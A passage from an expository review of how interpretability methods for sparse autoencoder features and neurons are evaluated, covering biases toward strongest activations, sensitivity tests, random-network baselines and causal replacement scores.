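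Fereidouni and colleagues found that activations on different concepts are easier to separate in SAEs than in the model itself. On their score, 0 means that a unit's activations look the same for every concept and 1 means that they are completely distinct:

| Dataset | Gemma-2-2B | SAE with about 16,000 features | SAE with about 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
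| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Not all of this improvement comes from better separation between ranges. A unit that fires for only one of the concepts automatically scores 1, and SAEs probably have more of these units because their features are usually zero. The score also gives every concept equal weight, however rare or common it is. Still, in experiments that removed a concept by suppressing part of each unit's activity, a layer's score correlated at 0.77 with how selective the removal was.

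Activation ranges are a useful description of some units when the data is a fixed set of balanced classes. To apply them to ordinary text, a researcher would have to work out how often each concept occurs at each activation level, and include text that belongs to none of the classes.

### Scores that favour strong examples

A test of a label can have the same bias as the label. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a version of the simulation test in an appendix. GPT-4 writes an explanation from five of the text fragments that activate a feature most. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the activations on ten new fragments, of which five activate the feature strongly and five are random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

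Because the real activations are high on the strong fragments and mostly low on the random ones, an explanation can do well just by telling the two groups apart. Suppose the predictions and the real activations both average 9 on strong fragments and 1 on random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Suppose also that the predictions are no better than chance within either group. The correlation over both groups is then

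(8/2)² / [(8/2)² + 1²] = 16/17 = 0.94

On the random fragments alone it is zero. The explanation gets an almost perfect score without explaining any of the variation among ordinary activations.

The explanations scored much lower when tested on random fragments alone, so the original scores overstated how well anyone understood the features. SAE features still scored higher than alternatives such as the model's own coordinates and random directions, especially in early layers.

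The researchers can reasonably defend the mixed test. Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and most features fire strongly so rarely that a random sample of this size would usually include no strong activations. Random-only scores from small samples are therefore likely to be too low. A much larger sample would fix this. Oikarinen and Weng could test each explanation on 10,000 random images because SigLIP takes little compute to run. When a large sample would take too much compute, reporting the scores for strong and random fragments separately would at least show which kind an explanation gets right.

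Some explanations cover weak activations. GPT-4 described one feature as responding to the number 5, with moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. This explanation scored 0.57, the highest of the five the paper lists.

### People do worse with less extreme images

People have a similar problem with image models, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested in a 2023 experiment. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants see the nine images that activate a neuron most and the nine that activate it least, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. According to Oikarinen and Weng's summary, people can often make sense of a neuron's very strongest activations but quickly struggle to understand more of its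 range.

The human experiment cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that picks whichever of two new images looks more like one of the nine strongest-activating images. It matched people's choices fairly well in the early layers of a network. The program's accuracy fell when the new images had less extreme activations, both for neurons and for directions the researchers found by clustering the network's states.

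Participants' lower accuracy on less extreme images fits the idea that the strongest images are a poor guide to the rest of the range. But less extreme images are also closer together in activation, which would make the choice harder even if the neuron perfectly measured resemblance to its preferred image. A fairer test would keep the gap in activation the same. If the maximum is 10, participants could choose between images at 7 and 9 in one round, and between images at 1 and 3 in another. If they did well in the first round and no better than chance in the second, the nine strongest images would have been little help in judging the lower part of the range.

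### Features that stay silent on their own concept

Looking only at examples where a feature fires also hides the cases where it should fire and doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for these cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate the feature, the ten strongest and five others sampled in proportion to activation. The language model wrote ten new texts of the same kind, and the feature's sensitivity was the share of those texts on which it fired. They didn't give the language model a written description of the feature, because a wrong description could also cause a low score.

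They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. So a feature with a convincing label can miss most cases of its concept, but this seems to be uncommon.

Human judges compared some of the new texts with the original excerpts to check whether they were good imitations. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real excerpts that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the feature did not activate on suitable text, not because the language model wrote poor imitations.

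Sensitivity was lower on average in larger SAEs. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Feature absorption could contribute to this, because a larger SAE has more specific features that can activate in place of general ones.

The true share of insensitive features may be higher. Tian and colleagues excluded about four in five of the features in the largest SAE because they fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened excerpts. The test also counts any activation above zero as a success. A feature that averages 9 on its strongest excerpts and 0.1 on the new texts would get a perfect score, even though the difference would suggest that the new texts lack something important.

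### Convincing labels for random networks

An SAE can also produce features with good labels from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained SAEs on the original and randomised versions, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels with the fuzzing test of Paulo and colleagues. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions were very similar. The difference was clearer in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that the scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

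The test can detect meaningless features. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave the model new random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no word was represented the same way twice, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still represents each token by a fixed list of numbers, and its layers apparently preserve enough of that list for an SAE to recover it. The resulting feature fires on one word and is correctly labeled as doing so, but the label describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned. Consistent with this, the features of random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those of trained networks covered more tokens in later layers.

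Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread across tokens. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and 4 bits if it is split equally among 16. They calculated it only from the strongest examples, so a feature that fires strongly on one word and weakly on many related ones would look simpler than it is. For a graded feature, entropy calculated over the whole activation range would be more informative.

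One recommendation is to routinely run the same tests on a randomised version of the model. If labels score 0.85 on average for the trained model and 0.80 for the random one, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. This applies to the average, not to each feature, because a trained model clearly has some features that a random network would not produce.

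### Testing an explanation by its effects

A stronger test is to find out whether the network still works when the explanation takes the neuron's place. Oikarinen and Weng replaced a channel's real activation on each image with the activation that its explanation predicted, and measured how much the network's loss changed. For comparison, they replaced the activation with its average on every image. The score is

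1 − (total change in loss with predicted activations) / (total change in loss with average activations)

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that is no more useful than the average scores 0. If using the average changes the loss by a total of 50 and using the predictions changes it by 40, the score is 0.2.

The test uses randomly chosen images, so an explanation can't do well by describing only the strongest activations. In the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the three older methods scored no more than 0.022 on average. Linear explanations scored more than three times as high, but still only 0.073, even though their correlation was a respectable 0.38. By this standard, none of these methods can yet explain what most of these channels contribute to the network.

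Causal tests can still be biased towards strong activations, depending on which examples researchers choose. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* removes earlier features one at a time to find which ones cause a later feature to fire. In its main example, the later feature predicts a closing bracket, and the researchers sampled 20 contexts in which that feature was above half of its maximum. If the same cutoff were applied to the invented skiing feature, at least 9,100 of its 10,000 activations would be too weak to qualify. If the weaker activations have a different cause, such a test would miss it.
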